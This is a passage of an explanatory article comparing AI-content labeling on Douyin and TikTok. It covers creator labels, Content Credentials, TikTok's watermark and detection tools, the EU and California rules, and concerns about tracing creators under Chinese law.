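
Labeling seems most useful for ordinary creators and careless ones, while fraud needs other remedies. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court said buyers defrauded by AI celebrity impersonations can claim punitive damages under consumer law, which CCTV summarized as a refund plus three times the price. This remedy doesn't depend on whether the video was labeled.

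For people who leave the label off, the threat of punishment matters more, but it is still vague. Experts told Xinhua in February that the penalties for breaking the labeling rules needed to be clearer. The April action did little to help, because companies can't tell from the published reports what penalty a violation carries.

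## How do TikTok's labels differ?

TikTok requires creators to label AI-generated content only if it looks realistic. The company wrote this rule itself, and it took effect in April 2023, shortly before Douyin announced its own. TikTok has since added labels that don't depend on the creator, and laws in Europe and California now cover parts of its labeling system.

### From a creator's label to a hidden watermark

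TikTok's Community Guidelines at first let creators disclose AI content in a caption or sticker. In September 2023, TikTok added a dedicated label to its posting tools and said it would start testing automatic labels, according to its *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023).

TikTok found it hard to decide what creators should have to disclose, according to *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, a case study from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that TikTok sponsors. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* describes the disclosure rule as covering realistic-looking scenes or people. Goldman (2024) reported in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials* that cartoon-style videos were exempt. TikTok still used realism as the test in November 2026, according to Rodrigue's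 (2026) guide for marketers, *TikTok AI disclosure policy*.

An AI-drawn cartoon fox therefore needs a label on Douyin but not on TikTok. Under TikTok's narrower rule, viewers don't have to see labels on videos that nobody would mistake for real. But creators have to judge how a video will look to strangers, while under the Chinese rule they only need to know whether they used AI.

TikTok bans some AI content even when it's labeled. According to its policy page, this includes fake crisis events, false endorsements by public figures, and the likeness of anyone under 18 or of any private adult who hasn't given permission.

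In May 2024 TikTok began labeling some uploads automatically by reading Content Credentials, signed metadata about a file's origin. According to its *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024), TikTok was the first video-sharing platform to do so, and 37 million creators had already used its manual label. TikTok acknowledged that the automatic label worked only if the file still had its metadata when uploaded.

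In November 2025, TikTok announced an invisible watermark that only it can read (*More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content*, 2025). The company planned to add the watermark to videos made with its own AI tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to uploads with Content Credentials. It also began testing a control that lets people see more or less AI content in their feeds, but not remove it entirely.

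According to the same post, TikTok's labels now give more context about whether they came from the creator, TikTok's AI tools or its detection models. China's three grades instead use similar evidence to indicate how certain it is that content is AI-generated. TikTok's approach seems easier to interpret, because viewers can decide how much to trust a creator or a detector.

In July 2026 TikTok started testing better detection of accounts devoted to AI spam about politics, money and medicine, according to *AI content is about to get labelled, watermarked and scrutinised on TikTok* (Gupta, 2026). It also joined the steering committee of C2PA, the industry coalition behind Content Credentials, which gives it a say in the standard (C2PA, 2026).

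Two more tools followed in November. The first is a public website where anyone can upload an image or video, without an account, to check whether TikTok's AI features made or edited it. The site looks for Content Credentials and for the watermark, which TikTok calls VeraDura, according to IT之家's *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具* (2026). A negative result doesn't show that a file is authentic, because a fake made with another company's generator would also produce one.

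The second tool, likeness detection, searches TikTok for AI videos that appear to use a person's face. Politicians and creators with large followings can opt in, review the matches and report them, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Phelippeaux reported in *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d’IA générative* (2026) that only a handful of creators had the tool at launch. It addresses the misuse of people's faces, which labels don't prevent. For example, the video in which a Chinese seller cloned Wu Yue's face carried an AI notice.

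TikTok's count of labeled videos rose from 1.3 billion in November 2025 to 3 billion in July 2026 and 5 billion in November 2026. It grew by roughly 220 million a month in the first interval and nearly 500 million a month in the second. The increase could come from better detection, more AI videos or both. Like the Chinese totals, the count doesn't measure how many AI videos have no label.

### How Content Credentials work

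A Content Credential is a record that software attaches to a file. Under C2PA's technical specification, an AI video generator creates one in three steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, including a standard code meaning that an AI model created the content.
2. It computes a hash of the video, a short string that changes if anyone alters the video data.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate links that key to the company that runs the generator.

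The company normally signs the record, not the person who typed the prompt. If someone edits the video in another program that supports the standard, that program can add its own signed record and keep the earlier one. The file can therefore carry a history of several tools, whereas the Chinese record has room for only one producer and one distributor.

When the video reaches TikTok, the platform can check whether the signature is valid, whether it trusts the certificate's issuer, and whether the hash still matches the video. If all three checks succeed, TikTok knows which company signed the record and that the video hasn't changed since, but not whether the record's statements were true when the company signed them.

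The signature in a Content Credential makes it much harder to falsely name a generator as the source of a video. For example, a prankster could take real footage of a politician and add metadata that names a well-known generator as its producer. In China's format, the producer's name is a line of text, and the protective data that could expose the forgery is optional. A forged Content Credential would fail the signature check because the prankster doesn't have the generator's key.

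Like the Chinese record, a Content Credential doesn't work once the metadata is lost. It also works only if both the toolmaker and the platform cooperate, as The Business of Fashion noted in 2024. Chinese law requires them to cooperate, while participation in C2PA is largely voluntary, although some laws now push companies to take part.

### Is TikTok's labeling voluntary?

TikTok creators are required to declare AI-generated content. If they don't, TikTok can label the video itself, and its guidelines also allow it to restrict or remove the video. TikTok had much more freedom than Douyin when it wrote its rule, but it already faced some legal constraints in 2023.

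The EU's Digital Services Act, which began to apply to TikTok in late August 2023, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create. Article 35's list of possible measures includes prominent marks on deepfakes and an easy way for users to declare them. TikTok launched its creator label less than a month after becoming subject to the Act. The law may have influenced the timing, though TikTok mentioned only transparency and creativity in its announcement.

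The EU's AI Act is more specific. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and its two main labeling duties fall on different parties:

- Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can read.
- Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the amending law that granted this extension, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker.

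The EU doesn't require a label on all AI content, though news reports sometimes suggest it does. Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the scope of Article 50 as "easily overstated." Article 50 requires TikTok to mark what people make with its own AI tools, and it requires a cosmetics brand to disclose a deepfake in its advertisement. But it doesn't require TikTok to inspect every upload for signs of AI, which Article 6 of the Measures requires Douyin to do. The European Commission has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice on marking and labeling.

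American law is patchier, but California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free public tool for checking whether their system made something. A 2025 amendment set the law's starting date as 2 August 2026. TikTok's new checking site closely resembles the tool the law requires, so it may be less voluntary than the announcement implied.

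From 1 January 2027, the amendment requires large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and show users what it indicates. It also bars them from knowingly removing that data. This is close to the metadata check in China's Article 6, but California doesn't require platforms to find AI content without metadata. An earlier California law went further by making platforms remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

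The joint venture that runs the American app sets its own moderation policy, so it could adopt a different labeling rule, but it is unclear whether it has. The American and international apps still appear to develop features together, or at least in parallel. Months before TikTok's likeness detection tool launched globally, a spokesperson for TikTok's US business confirmed a test with some American creators, according to AInauten's *TikTok is testing an AI likeness detection tool*.

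### Douyin and TikTok compared

| | Douyin | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Chinese law, along with Douyin's own rules | Mainly TikTok's own rules; EU and California law for some parts |
| Content covered | All AI-generated content | Content that looks realistic |
| Wording and certainty | The law has three grades: generated, may be generated, suspected. Douyin's creator label states AI use as fact | An AI label, with context on whether the creator, TikTok's tools or its detection prompted it |
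| Metadata | The national standard's record; signature optional | Content Credentials; signature required. TikTok adds its own watermark to some videos |
| Posts without a declaration | Creators must choose one of six tags; Douyin adds an AI label if it finds metadata or suspects AI | No compulsory choice of tag; TikTok adds a label if it finds Content Credentials or detects AI |
| Sanctions | Penalties from Douyin, and from the regulator for users and companies | Restriction or removal by TikTok; fines for companies that break Article 50 |
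| Published data | Removed videos and penalized accounts | Over 5 billion labeled videos; removal figures |

Like Douyin, TikTok publishes no error rate for its detection models. It says it removes more than 99% of rule-breaking AI content before any user reports it. That figure covers only violations TikTok has found, so it isn't a detection rate and leaves out fakes that both the software and viewers miss.

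### The hailstorm clip on TikTok

If the maker of the Jimeng video of giant hailstones from the Douyin example posted the original file on TikTok, they would have to label it because the scene looks real. If they labeled it, viewers would see an AI label, much as they would on Douyin.

If the maker doesn't disclose that a Jimeng video is AI-generated, a platform can identify it from its metadata only if the platform reads that format. Jimeng's file contains the metadata record that Chinese law requires, which Douyin reads. In its announcements, TikTok mentions Content Credentials and its own watermark but not the Chinese record. Unless Jimeng also writes Content Credentials, TikTok probably has to rely on its detection models, even though the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated in plain text. The Chinese label in the opening frame might help a detector or a viewer who can read it.

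No public evidence shows that either app reads the other's format. Chen (2026) wrote in *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* that the new checking site also looks for marks from other ByteDance apps. But TikTok's own description, quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*, mentions only "TikTok's AI creation features." Even if Chen is right, the site checks files that people choose to upload there, not every post. Douyin says it responds to "relevant metadata" but does not name Content Credentials.

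ByteDance could solve this for its own products by having Jimeng write both the Chinese record and the Content Credential. A file can hold both, but if a service changes the Chinese record after another tool has signed the file, the hash may no longer match and the Content Credential can fail its check. The service would then need to sign the file again.

The friend's copy has lost its first two seconds and its metadata, so the two apps are in nearly the same position. Each depends on an honest uploader or a good detector. Douyin has an advantage because it forces the friend to choose a tag. TikTok would have an advantage if the clip had come from its own AI tools, because its watermark might survive the trimming.

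| Version posted | Douyin | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Original, not declared | Metadata leads to an AI notice | Probably depends on detection |
| Copy without metadata, declared | AI notice | AI label |
| Copy without metadata, not declared | Depends on detection | Depends on detection |
| Cartoon version of the storm | Needs a label | Needs no label |

TikTok might also remove the realistic versions, even if they are labeled. Its policy bans AI content that misleads people about real events, and a reviewer could well treat a hailstorm wrecking cars in a named city as a fake crisis. On Douyin, the regulator can also penalize people for posting false disasters, as it did with those who posted AI-generated fires.

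### Who can trace a video to its maker?

Chinese officials openly say that one purpose of the labels is to make content traceable. If the police can find the person behind a fake earthquake video, they can stop the rumor sooner, and others may be less willing to make one. The same applies to a seller who clones a doctor's voice. The quick fake-news investigation that the Xi'an researchers described is the most concrete evidence for this argument, but it is only one case.

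The metadata identifies the generation service and the video, but not the user. However, the Provisions also require deep synthesis services to verify their users' real identities, for example through a phone or ID number. An investigator can therefore identify the user by taking the video's number from the metadata and asking the company which account it belongs to.

This is worrying because Chinese authorities interpret "rumor" broadly. In January 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for "false comments" after he warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. They withdrew the reprimand after his death. That case didn't involve AI, but a system that finds people who spread rumors can also find someone who makes an AI cartoon mocking a local official or uses a synthetic voice to describe a real scandal anonymously.

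Content Credentials raise a milder version of the problem. They can include the creator's name, the device and the time of creation, according to Swipe Insight's *Adobe* (2024), a repost of the software company's announcement. The name is optional, and the standard doesn't require a company to verify its users or keep logs about them. But TikTok has its own account records, which a court can order it to hand over. It also hasn't explained exactly what information its watermark contains, and outsiders can't read the watermark to find out.

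A professional fraudster can avoid this kind of tracing by stripping the metadata, but someone who uses Jimeng to make a joke about an official and posts the file unchanged leaves the number in it.
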